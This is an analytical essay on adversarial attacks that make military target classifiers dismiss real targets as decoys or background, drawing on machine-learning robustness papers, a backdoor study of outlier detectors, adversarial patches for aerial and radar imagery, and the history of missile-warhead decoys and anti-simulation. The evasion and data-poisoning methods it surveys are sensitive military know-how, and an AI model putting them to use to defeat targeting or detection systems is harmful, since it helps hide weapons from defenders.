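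If an attacker alters an image of a tank and the classifier labels it "null", the defender wins. Hosseini and colleagues use the same rule because a NULL label "signals a suspicious activity". They add that discarding an input may do little harm, and that a human can inspect it or the system can take another measurement.

Rejecting a suspicious input is sensible for many civilian systems because it leads to a cautious action that limits the harm. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects an attack on its cameras, pulls over and waits for instructions. A doctor who suspects that someone has tampered with a scan can order a new one. But a drone that labels a launcher "null" and flies on has done what the launcher's crew wanted. Unless someone examines what the drone rejected, the result is a false dismissal.

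Mahmood and colleagues' own results show how much can depend on the scoring rule. They tested nine defences against attackers who could query the classifier and train a copy of it. Only two could answer "null", one when several networks disagreed and the other when an input failed a statistical test. On CIFAR-10, these were the only two to improve on an undefended network by more than 25 percentage points against any attack. The better one raised the defender's score by 67 points against one attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 17 points. Neither defence had a trained null class, so their results are limited evidence about dustbins in particular. But a score that counts every null as a win will favour defences that can answer "null".

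Abbasi and colleagues reported rejections separately from errors, so their experiment can be rescored for a military use. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for clean images and for three standard attacks, all prepared on a separate network.

| | Ordinary network: correct | Ordinary network: wrong | With dustbin: correct | With dustbin: wrong | With dustbin: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
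| Clean images | 90.5% | 9.5% | 86.7% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 36.2% | 63.8% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepFool | 56.8% | 43.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% | 40.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.5% | 57.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% | 39.5% |

The dustbin is a clear success by the usual rule. Under the fast gradient sign attack, which slightly changes all the pixels of an image at once, it cuts the share of wrong labels from 64% to 25%. But suppose the ten classes are ten types of armoured vehicle, all worth engaging. The ordinary network has no reject label, so it labels every vehicle as some target and the army engages them all, even if the label is often the wrong type. The network with the dustbin rejects 45% of the vehicles under attack and nearly 9% without an attack.

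This comparison is a little unfair to the dustbin, because a real detector would already have a background class and would dismiss some vehicles even without a dustbin. A commander may also care about the wrong labels. If some of the ten classes were ambulances or buses, rejecting a doubtful vehicle could prevent a terrible mistake. But the published gains do not carry over to targeting as they stand. For example, Mendolia's bias towards "none of the above" lowers an attacker's score under the usual rule, but in a target classifier it could make the system ignore more real targets.

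As with Chow's rule, whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors and rejections do, and a dustbin class can still be worthwhile. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it caught 96% of unrelated photographs of the kind it had trained on. If a decoy class caught 96% of 90 decoys and wrongly dismissed 45% of ten launchers, about nine objects would remain, and the army could destroy five or six launchers with nine missiles. Without the class, it would fire 20 missiles to destroy two launchers.

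The digit experiment supports the opposite conclusion. The dustbin rejected 99.6% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign attack, and a decoy class that dismissed launchers at that rate would miss nearly all of them. Neither figure is a forecast for vehicles. Real decoys resemble launchers far more than unrelated photographs resemble cats and ships, so it would be hard to catch 96% of decoys without also dismissing many launchers. The attacks in these experiments were also designed to produce a wrong label while avoiding the dustbin, whereas a crew that wants its launcher ignored would try to have it classified into the dustbin.

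## Whether a target can be pushed into the reject class: machine-learning experiments

Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has measured how hard it is to deliberately get an object rejected. An image is "familiar" if it belongs to a class the network has learned. An attacker can make a familiar image look unfamiliar, which corresponds to a false dismissal, or make an unfamiliar image look familiar, which corresponds to a false engagement. Almost all the experiments alter the pixels of small photographs, so they are evidence of how networks respond to an ideal disguise, not of how well fabric and paint would work.

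### The attacker's objective

Let x be the image of a real target, δ the change that the attacker makes to it, and ε the limit on the size of that change. Against an explicit reject class, the attacker looks for the change that makes some reject label as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \; \max_{r \in R} \; p_r(x + \delta)$$

The attack succeeds once that probability exceeds the probability of every target label. If the system uses an OOD score S that is high for familiar images, the attacker tries to lower it:

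$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \; S(x + \delta), \qquad \text{success if } S(x + \delta) < \lambda$$

When S is the highest class probability, an attacker lowers it by making the network spread its probability evenly over the classes, as *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes. The reverse attack makes the network confident that an unfamiliar image belongs to some class, no matter which.

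Most studies search for δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker takes many small steps, each in the direction that helps the attack most, and trims the change whenever it exceeds the limit. The limit is usually 8/255, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, or about 3%, which a person would hardly notice. A real disguise can change a launcher's appearance by far more than 3%, but its crew cannot choose a separate colour for every pixel in the enemy's camera. The attackers in most of these experiments also know everything about the network, which a crew would not.

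### Attacks in both directions

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) ran both attacks on seven methods of detecting unfamiliar images. The networks learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in six other collections, including handwritten digits and photographs of textures. The results are given as AUROC, the percentage of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the detector ranks the unfamiliar image as less familiar. Guessing gives 50, and a score near 0 means that the attack has reversed the ranking. The table averages the scores over the six collections, with attacks at the usual limit.

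| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| OSAD | 79.1 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 |

Outlier exposure trains a network to give uncertain predictions on a set of unfamiliar images, without adversarially altering any of them. It detects unaltered unfamiliar images very well, but an attack can make it reject familiar images or accept unfamiliar ones.

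ATOM is the closest of the seven to having a decoy class, because it adds an explicit reject class to the ordinary ones. Its training included attacked versions of unfamiliar images but not of familiar ones. As a result, it resists fairly well when an attacker tries to pass off something unfamiliar as familiar, but hardly at all when the attacker wants a familiar image rejected. An army could easily make the same mistake, because it would notice missiles wasted on decoys and train its classifier on the most deceptive decoys it could find, but might never think to train it on launchers that pose as decoys.

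This weakness comes from the training, not necessarily from the reject class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained four small networks on points in a plane, where perfect protection was possible. Training against attacks in one direction protected a network only in that direction, while training against attacks in both directions protected it fully.

The last five methods in the table all had some training against attacks on familiar images. Each method's average is still 2 to 6 points lower when familiar images are attacked, a small gap that disappears for some collections. When the familiar set was CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, none of the methods did better than guessing if the attacker altered both kinds of image at once.

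Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, mostly found the opposite order in ordinary networks not trained against attacks. These are their AUROC results at the limit of 8/255 for two common scores, the highest class probability and the energy score.

| Familiar classes | Score | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked |
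|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest probability | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest probability | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 2.1 | 5.2 |

In three of the four rows, making a familiar image look strange was the harder task, but it still made the detector perform far worse than guessing.

Stoica and colleagues also found that a defence can work in only one direction. A method called PRO alters each image to lower the network's confidence before scoring it. Added to an existing detector on CIFAR-10, PRO raised the AUROC from 35.5 to 54.1 when familiar images were attacked, but only from 17.9 to 19.6 when unfamiliar images were. Their own method, which scores many noisy copies of each image, reached about 59 in both directions. But their attacks targeted only the underlying score, so an attack tailored to the complete defence might do better.

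### Why the harder direction changes

An attacker can make an unfamiliar image look familiar by raising the score of just one class, but may have to lower the scores of many classes at once to make a familiar image look unfamiliar. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, using TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 20 classes treated as familiar and 180 as unfamiliar. A single-step attack could raise the typical unfamiliar image's familiarity score above 99% of all the original scores. The opposite attack could not push the typical familiar image into the bottom 1%.

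However, the attacker only has to make a familiar image score lower than the new ones. A stronger, multi-step attack lowered the AUROC from 83 to 6, and the reverse attack lowered it to 1.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know which images were familiar and altered all of them in the same way. This attacker did more damage by trying to make every image look new than by trying to make them all look familiar. A launcher crew knows that its launcher is real, so the relevant results are those for the informed attacker.

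The choice of score can also reverse which attack is more effective. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked one large image network and scored its output in several ways. When the score was the highest class probability, the AUROC was 44.8 for attacks on familiar images and 17.2 for attacks on unfamiliar ones. When the score was based on the distance between an image's features and the centre of the nearest class, the AUROC was 13.6 for attacks on familiar images and 49.5 for attacks on unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that features can leave a cluster in any direction but have to move in a particular direction to enter one. Switching from the first score to the second might therefore make false engagements harder to cause and false dismissals easier.

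None of these figures measures how often a classifier would falsely dismiss a launcher. AUROC compares rankings across all possible thresholds, but a fielded classifier would use one, and the share of launchers it dismissed would depend on that threshold.

### Averages that hide the difference

Some published results do not separate the two directions. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) averages each method's results over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks, and over six collections of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, ATOM has an average AUROC of 80.1, compared with 77.4 for the rival method ATD.

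Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the same two methods on CIFAR-100 with attacks aimed directly at the detection score. ATD's AUROC was almost the same whether they attacked familiar images (73.4) or unfamiliar ones (73.9). ATOM's was 72.8 when they attacked unfamiliar images but only 8.9 when they attacked familiar ones. The two studies used different attacks and image collections, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but if an army chose ATOM for its higher average, an enemy could very easily make the system reject real targets.

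Li and colleagues identify a related error in earlier work. Many detectors treat any attacked image as unfamiliar, even if it shows a familiar object, and so raise needless alarms. A targeting system that ignored unfamiliar objects would raise no alarm if it made the same error.

### Rejection compared with a wrong label

Getting a classifier to reject an object is a fairly separate task from getting it to mislabel the object as another familiar class. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the class labels of a network protected by ATD, its accuracy fell to 62%, but its AUROC fell only slightly, from 94.3 without any attack to 91.8. When they attacked the detection score instead, the AUROC fell to 83.7 and the accuracy stayed at 85%. A pattern that makes a T-72 look like a T-62 may therefore do little to make a classifier reject it.

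For a classifier with a rejection threshold, it is possible to prove which error takes the smaller change. Suppose the classifier names a target only if its top probability is at least t, where t is above one half, and suppose the smallest change that makes it name the wrong target is δ. Now apply that change gradually. The probability of the correct label starts at t or above and ends below one half, so at some point it equals exactly one half. No other label can have more than one half at that point, so none reaches t and the classifier rejects the image. This happens before the change is complete, and therefore

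$$d_{\text{reject}}(x) < d_{\text{wrong label}}(x)$$

where each d is the size of the smallest change that causes the error. With a threshold of 0.7, it always takes less to get a launcher dismissed than to get it confidently misnamed.

The proof does not apply if the designer first adds up the target probabilities, as suggested earlier. It also does not apply to an explicit decoy class, because the classifier may switch from one type of tank to another without "decoy" ever being the most likely label. The proof does not establish how large the difference is.

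*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) examined CCAT, a method that trains a network to be less certain about altered images and then rejects uncertain ones. On handwritten digits, with every pixel free to change by up to 40% of its range, CCAT avoided wrong labels for 75.5% of the digits, which is a good result if a rejection counts as a win for the defender. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of no more than 2% was enough to cause a rejection.

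Other methods did not share this weakness. Chen and colleagues calculated each method's loss on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1, in two ways. The first ignored all rejections of altered images, and the second counted rejections toward the loss when the change was at most a twentieth of the limit. CCAT's loss rose from 0.72 to 1.00, while the loss of a network with ordinary training against attacks and a confidence threshold rose only from 0.500 to 0.501. How easily a rejection can be caused therefore depends heavily on what the training rewards.

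### Training with a rejection option

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, trained two functions together under attack. One function f chooses between two classes, written y = −1 and y = +1, and the other, r, decides whether to answer at all. The costs are those of Chow's rule, 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, and training minimises the worst cost that an attacker can cause within the limit ε:

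$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \Big( \mathbf{1}[\,y f(x') \leq 0 \text{ and } r(x') > 0\,] + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r(x') \leq 0\,] \Big)$$

Kato and colleagues assume that c, the penalty for rejecting an input, lies between 0 and one half. If there were no penalty, the system could reject everything. If the penalty were one half or more, rejecting would never be better than guessing, because a random guess between two classes is wrong only half the time.

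In a targeting system, this cost function would steer training towards false dismissals. Labelling a launcher "not a target" after its appearance has been altered to fool the classifier adds 1 to the cost, while rejecting it adds only c, although the drone flies on in both cases. Training would therefore favour rejecting launchers that are hard to classify under such attacks. The formula also uses the same c for every object, so rejecting a launcher adds no more to the cost than rejecting a fuel truck, although ignoring the launcher is worse.

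Chen and colleagues object to the usual scoring rule because it attaches no cost to rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. Their example is a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to intervene. They argue that a classifier should be able to recognise a slightly altered image, so rejecting it should be expensive, while rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. They call this stratified rejection. If r is the size of the alteration, one version of the cost is a step and the other is a ramp:

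$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \leq \alpha_0 \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1, the penalty for rejecting an image is 1 if the image is unaltered, 0.5 if it is altered by half the limit, and 0 if it is altered by the full limit.

The high penalty for rejecting slightly altered images suits target recognition, because mud, shadow or a few branches should not be enough to get a launcher dismissed. But a heavily disguised launcher is just as dangerous as a bare one, so for real targets the penalty should not fall as the disguise improves. Setting α₀ to 1 in the step version keeps it from falling by counting every rejection within the limit as a full error. The classifier may still fail to recognise a very well disguised launcher, but that failure will count in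 the score.

Chen and colleagues also built a classifier to suit their loss function. It tries small alterations of each image and rejects the image if any of them changes the label, so in effect it rejects images close to a border between classes. On CIFAR-10, its loss was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier method, counting both wrong labels and rejections after small changes.

In their worked example, every image is at least 0.75ε from the nearest border, and the classifier rejects anything within 0.25ε of a border. An attacker who previously needed a change of 0.75ε to cause a wrong label now needs a larger one to get a wrong label accepted, which is the improvement Chen and colleagues want. But a change of 0.5ε may now be enough to get a launcher rejected. If the border lies between two types of tank, the original classifier would never have dismissed the vehicle there, so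 the reject zone creates a new way to escape.

### Tampered training data

An attacker with access to the training data can prepare a false dismissal in advance. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) studies "backdoors", in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training set so that the trained network reacts to a hidden mark but otherwise behaves normally. One kind of mark lowers the network's confidence on familiar objects so that it rejects them, and another makes it treat unfamiliar objects as familiar.

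The attacker in the experiments could see and modify a tenth of the training data. On a task built from photographs of city streets, the AUROC was 84.1 for ordinary images and 2.3 for marked ones. The best of seven existing backdoor defences raised the AUROC for marked images to 15.8. These results combine both kinds of mark, so they don't measure how often the network rejected familiar objects. The marks were faint digital patterns, and a drone's camera might not register similar marks on a vehicle.

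An army gathers many of its training images from territory that its enemy controls, so the enemy can influence the data without breaking into a computer. The earlier suggestion of putting a conspicuous flaw on every decoy might work even if all the labels were correct, though Taghavi and Mirzaei did not test it. If an attacker can break in, altering the model or its data may be the better option. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that, given access, cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs.

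### Radar and aerial images

Researchers have also attacked neural networks that interpret the kinds of images armies use. Some attacks alter a finished image in a computer, and others simulate a physical object and its effect on the sensor. A few place a real object in front of a real sensor, which is the only direct test of a disguise.

For radar, the evidence comes only from simulations. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) system, although the literature calls many of the simulated attacks "physical". Methods developed for cameras do not work on radar, because radar forms its images differently. Most proposals instead use objects, usually metal reflectors, that change the echo without transmitting anything. Like adding fabric to a tank, adding a reflector supplies an extra signal but leaves the vehicle's own echo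 in place.

An attack on a radar classifier that has no reject label can only make it mistake one vehicle for another. An attack on a detector comes closer to getting a real target dismissed, because a detector that misses an object has in effect classed it as background. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a barely visible change to radar images that made detectors perform worse, including detectors other than the one it was designed for. Physical use remains a proposal, though they see strong potential for it because the change imitates the effect of electronic jamming on the radar signal.

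Work on aerial photographs has gone further, with patterned patches for vehicles and aircraft and some trials in the physical world. A patch must still work after printing, in changing light and when blurred by a distant camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) focuses on the step from digital design to real object. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) considers decals seen from almost directly overhead and accounts for which colours printer inks can produce. One earlier design it cites is a rust-style patch, which a human analyst might find less suspicious than a bright abstract pattern.

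These patches are meant to make a detector miss or misread an object, which is a weaker effect than making it recognise the object as a decoy. There appears to be no public outdoor test in which a real military vehicle was misclassified as an explicit decoy or confuser class. The strong results on CIFAR-10 therefore show that networks can be vulnerable to this error, but not how often a disguised launcher would be mistaken for a decoy.

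### RAND's doubts about feasibility

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the American research organisation RAND examined whether such attacks would be practical in war. They looked at attacks that hide objects from an algorithm, which is the error a launcher crew wants. They found that many of the attacks would be infeasible to design and deploy, because the attacker would have to know too much about the system and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. The academic literature, by contrast, gives the impression that most of the US Defense Department's AI systems are in constant danger. The researchers also pointed to proven techniques that do not rely on adversarial attacks.

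This is a good reason to doubt that an army could reproduce the PGD results on a battlefield, where a crew would have to recreate a precise pattern on a dirty vehicle.

RAND's objection is weaker if a crew makes its launcher look like its own inflatable decoy. But without access to the network, the crew cannot calculate which of the decoy's features matter most, so it would have to copy as many as possible, including those hardest to reproduce on a working launcher, such as a cold engine.

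## Whether real hardware can pass for a decoy: the case of missile warheads

To pass for an inflatable decoy, a launcher has to hide its weight and its heat. Designers of nuclear missiles have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s, but they have a big advantage because a warhead spends most of its flight in space, where heavy and light objects follow the same path.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), which its study group revised in 2025, describes the flight of a missile from North Korea to the United States. The engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the spent final stage, debris and any decoys, before falling through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The American system now called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which Sessler and colleagues assessed when it was still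 a plan, tries to hit the warhead while it coasts. An interceptor rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which has to distinguish the warhead from the surrounding objects and collide with it.

### Replicas, varied signatures and anti-simulation

Sessler and colleagues describe three ways of using decoys against such a system. One is to use replicas of the warhead. To the defence's sensors, a replica must have much the same shape, radar echo and heat output as the warhead, though it doesn't have to fool the human eye. It may also have to spin and wobble in the same way. The United States fielded replicas in the 1960s.

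Copies are rarely perfect, and a flaw that all the replicas share can reveal the warhead. If the warhead's brightness is 10 on some scale and every replica's is 9, a good enough sensor can pick out the warhead. Signature diversity avoids this by making the decoys differ from one another. If their brightness varies between 7 and 13, the warhead at 10 no longer stands out, unless the defence knows its exact brightness in advance.

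Anti-simulation changes the warhead as well as the decoys, for example by hiding the warhead in one of many similar balloons. An empty balloon can closely resemble a balloon with a warhead inside, even though it looks little like a bare warhead.

A short inequality shows why this is easier for the attacker. Let w₀ be the sensor reading of a bare warhead, D the set of readings that the attacker can produce with a decoy, and W the set it can produce with a warhead, disguised or bare. Then

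$$\min_{w \in W,\; d \in D} \lVert w - d \rVert \;\leq\; \min_{d \in D} \lVert w_0 - d \rVert$$

The right side is the smallest difference the attacker can achieve by working on the decoys alone, and the left side is the smallest it can achieve by working on the warhead as well. The left side can't be larger, because the attacker can always leave the warhead bare. How much smaller it is depends on how far a disguise can change the real object, and a warhead is unusually easy to change.

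The attacker can also combine anti-simulation with signature diversity by giving every balloon a different shape and temperature. None of the objects then looks like a bare warhead, and the empty balloons have no common appearance that the defence could learn. A trained decoy class would be of little use, because the balloon with the warhead would be just one more variation. The attacker therefore doesn't need the defence to have a decoy class.

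### Why space suits a disguise

In space, a balloon keeps pace with a warhead because there is no air to slow it. Air slows an object at the rate

$$a_{\text{drag}} = \frac{\rho v^2 C_D A}{2m}$$

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the frontal area, C_D a number that depends on the shape, and m the mass. In space ρ is practically zero, so the mass makes no difference. In the atmosphere, a balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows down a hundred times as sharply.

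According to the American Physical Society, the air strips away lightweight decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. That is usually too late for the defence to act. Interceptors stationed close to a city could wait that long, but they can protect only a small area. An interceptor that works only in space can't wait, and Sessler and colleagues add that the defence may have to launch it before knowing whether the decoys will separate in time.

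The other cues are easier to hide in space than on the ground. Radio waves don't pass through a metal-coated cover, so radar can't detect what is inside. An object's temperature in sunlight depends on how much light its surface absorbs and how readily that surface gives off heat, so an attacker can choose surfaces that bring a heavy object and a light one to similar temperatures. The attacker would also have to compensate for the heat a nuclear warhead produces, which could warm its cover. Sessler and colleagues thought this was possible.

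The kill vehicle's own sensor also provides very little detail. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019), a Union of Concerned Scientists review, explains that a warhead or balloon remains a point of light until one or two seconds before impact, when the kill vehicle can no longer change course by much. Until then, the sensor measures only how bright each object is in several infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates. Ground radars can add information, but the American Physical Society notes that the United States has fewer high-resolution radars watching the route than Sessler and colleagues assumed. The real defence is therefore weaker in this respect than the one they judged inadequate.

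### How much a crowd of decoys achieves

In Sessler and colleagues' example, 250 interceptors face two warheads among 500 decoys. If the defence can't tell the objects apart and every interceptor destroys the object it is aimed at, the chance of hitting both warheads is

$$\frac{250}{502} \times \frac{249}{501} \approx 0.248$$

The attacker therefore has at least a 75% chance of getting a warhead through, assuming the defence fires all its interceptors. A real commander might hold some back in case the first missiles carried only decoys and the warheads came later.

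The system that the United States built is much smaller. The American Physical Society counts 44 interceptors and expects the defence to fire four or five at each object it can't rule out, so it would run out of interceptors after 11 objects at most. Firing several makes up for the interceptors' unreliability. They destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and if each shot succeeded independently 55% of the time, four shots would destroy an object 96% of the time. But a design flaw common to all the interceptors would make them fail together, and extra shots at a decoy balloon would use up interceptors without stopping a warhead.

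In these calculations the defence has too many objects to shoot at, but it never mistakes the warhead for something to ignore. Doubling the decoys to 1,000 would raise the attacker's chance from 75% to 94%, so an attacker with plenty of decoys has little more to gain from a filter that discards the warhead. With only ten decoys, the defence in this example could shoot at all 12 objects, and a warhead would escape only if the defence dismissed it or missed. Looking harmless therefore matters most when the defender has plenty of ammunition, a condition that fits an army with cheap drones better than a missile defence.

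### What the intercept tests tried

Sessler and colleagues wrote after the first two intercept tests. Wright reviews all 18 tests held up to 2018 and compares the decoys with the mock warhead as they would have appeared to the kill vehicle's sensor.

| Tests | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | One balloon, about six times brighter than the warhead | Hit |
| 2000 (two tests) | Same type of balloon, which failed to deploy properly in the second test | Both missed |
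| 2001 (two tests) | One smaller balloon, probably still over three times brighter | Both hit |
| 2002 (two tests) | The same balloon and two small ones, a third to half as bright as the warhead | Both hit |
| 2002–2005 (three tests) | None reached the stage of telling objects apart | All failed early |
| 2006–2008 (three tests) | None in two tests; failed to deploy in the third | Two hits, one glancing blow |
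| 2010–2013 (three tests) | Planned | All failed |
| 2014 | Apparently two; the agency rated the task near its minimum difficulty | Hit |
| 2017 | Apparently one, much dimmer than the warhead | Hit |

The kill vehicle's computer held predictions of how each object would look and searched for the best match. According to a Pentagon briefing on the 1999 test, the kill vehicle first detected the balloon by itself and recognised it as the balloon from its appearance. The software therefore had something like an explicit decoy class, but it covered only one decoy, whose description the testers had supplied beforehand.

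An accident during a July 2000 test hints at how fragile target discrimination might be. During the test, officials told Ronald Kadish, head of the missile defence programme, that the balloon decoy had not deployed properly. "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," Kadish said, adding that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody found out whether the misshapen balloon would have made it harder for the kill vehicle to identify the warhead.

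None of the tests Wright describes used a disguised warhead. The American Physical Society reports that, as of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures, and that every successful test took place when the kill vehicle could see a brightly sunlit target against a dark sky. Wright adds that the 2017 target was spinning steadily, which kept its brightness constant. A tumbling warhead would flicker and be harder to hit. The tests are good evidence that the interceptor can hit an object it has been programmed to recognise, but they show almost nothing about whether anti-simulation would work.

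Later official assessments have done little to change this. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for the 2025 fiscal year, also states that flight and ground tests have covered too little variety in realistic countermeasures, and that testers often design flights to demonstrate a new capability rather than to imitate war. During that year the system used a new radar in Alaska to track a target representing an intercontinental missile, but only simulated the interception.

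The United States is developing a new interceptor that will carry several kill vehicles. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports progress after an 18-month delay caused by motor problems. More kill vehicles would let the defence hit more objects, which would help against many decoys. But the American Physical Society points out that they wouldn't help it tell warheads from decoys, a problem it describes as unsolved.

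### The reply that countermeasures are hard too

A defence that struggles with decoys doesn't prove that an attacker can build good ones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues this from history. Its *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* criticises the debate for still relying heavily on the calculations of Sessler and colleagues, now a quarter of a century old, and examines how countermeasure programmes actually went.

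The US Air Force began formal work on countermeasures in 1958, but by 1967 only one of its missile types, the Titan II, had dedicated ones. A dispenser for another missile released chaff, a cloud of fine strands that reflect radar, but in tests the cloud did not fully hide the warhead. By one account, developing chaff took the United States almost a decade. Releasing it reliably turned out to require a steerable platform in space, which engineers could then use to release more warheads instead of decoys. In 1969 the Air Force concluded that sending only warheads, without decoys, was the least risky way through a sophisticated defence.

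The Navy's first set of countermeasures for its Polaris missile took nearly three years to deliver and was unsuited to the Soviet defence it was meant to beat. The jammers and chaff worked at the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for Soviet radars to detect. CSIS concludes that the real cost is in testing. The main American programme had spent more than $1.9 billion by 1978, and by 1991 a single flight test could cost as much as $100 million.

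The $1.9 billion is a poor measure of how hard decoys are to build, because the programme also developed new kinds of warhead. Its plans for 1973 set aside $2 million for decoys and about $25 million for manoeuvring warheads. That might mean decoys were cheap, or that the Air Force had lost interest in them.

CSIS also notes that a countermeasure can take years to design and test, while the defender can make it obsolete by updating the software that distinguishes targets from decoys, and the attacker may never learn of the update. This weakens the advantage an attacker gains by designing countermeasures after the defence has built its hardware. But a software update helps only if the sensors register some difference between the disguised warhead and a decoy.

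The two sides also disagree about how much testing an attacker needs. CSIS cites the National Academies' 2012 advice that an adversary would struggle to have confidence in its countermeasures without extensive tests, which the United States might observe and learn from. The American Physical Society accepts that lookalike decoys might need flight tests, but suggests that unobserved ground tests could be adequate for balloons that enclose a warhead. Ground tests could plausibly show how a cover looks to radar and infrared sensors, but they are a less convincing way to check the release of many balloons from a moving rocket, since balloons failed to deploy properly in two of the American tests.

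These sources are also not fully independent of one another. Wright belonged to the group that produced *Countermeasures*, and Steve Fetter took part in both that study and the American Physical Society's. The Society's study cites *Countermeasures* for its claim that balloons can mimic a warhead. The later reports add new evidence about the defence, but very little about whether the disguise works.

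### Whether any of these cases involved a disguised warhead

Most of the history in the CSIS account concerns decoys, jammers and chaff. In 1961 the Soviet Union flew three countermeasures against its own experimental defence, and its designer, Grigory Kisunko, later described the results. The operators could tell the inflatable decoys from the warhead and intercepted the warhead early. A device to reduce the warhead's radar echo did not open. A jammer worked until the operators changed the pattern of their radar pulses.

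The second of these altered the warhead to make it fainter, which is closer to ordinary camouflage than to imitating a decoy. The trials were also less of a defeat for the attacker than they sound. Kisunko had reason to think well of the defence, and the institute that built the countermeasures recorded that a state commission thought highly of them after twelve more flights, ending in 1963. At most, the trials show that early inflatable decoys could fail against a real radar. They don't show what would have happened if the warhead had been inside one.

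The American programme tested balloons that enclosed a warhead. CSIS lists "multiple types" and classes them as anti-simulation, but gives no results. Public evidence therefore shows little more than that engineers took the idea seriously enough to build the balloons.

Britain went further with Chevaline, an upgrade to its Polaris missiles designed to get past the defences around Moscow. Each missile released 27 decoys, and a disguise made its two warheads look like the decoys on radar, which is a plain case of anti-simulation. Chevaline was in service from 1982 to 1996. CSIS calls the project troubled, and its cost had reached about £1 billion by 1979. To make room for the new equipment, the Navy gave up one of the three warheads on each missile and about a fifth of the missile's range, which left its submarines a smaller area of sea to hide in.

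Chevaline shows that a country with a mature nuclear programme and American help could field a disguised warhead. Disguising the warhead may reduce the weapon's fighting power, although most of the lost weight and range probably went on the decoys, the platform that released them and stronger warheads. Britain never used the system in combat against a Soviet radar, so its success rate is unknown. Chevaline was meant to give the defence too many credible targets, and it did not depend on the defence dismissing the warheads as decoys.

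North Korea is a better guide to what a less experienced state can do. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but the American Physical Society reports that South Korean video suggests the test failed. The probable failure is consistent with CSIS's view that such devices are difficult, though the test also shows that North Korea is willing to keep trying. No public evidence indicates that the test involved a disguised warhead.

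The most recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where American-made defences have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. CSIS cites this as a reason to doubt old assumptions, but doesn't describe the countermeasures or mention any disguised warhead. The evidence is also weak because Patriot, the American system that has defended Ukraine against such missiles, intercepts them inside the atmosphere, where the air has already separated light decoys from heavy warheads. DOT&E could not judge Patriot's performance in Ukraine because it has no access to the US Army's data.

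### From warheads to vehicles

A ground vehicle's weight shows in the tracks it leaves, and its engine gives off heat. A warhead also needs its disguise for less than half an hour, while a launcher may have to stay disguised for weeks, in changing weather, and still be able to leave at short notice.

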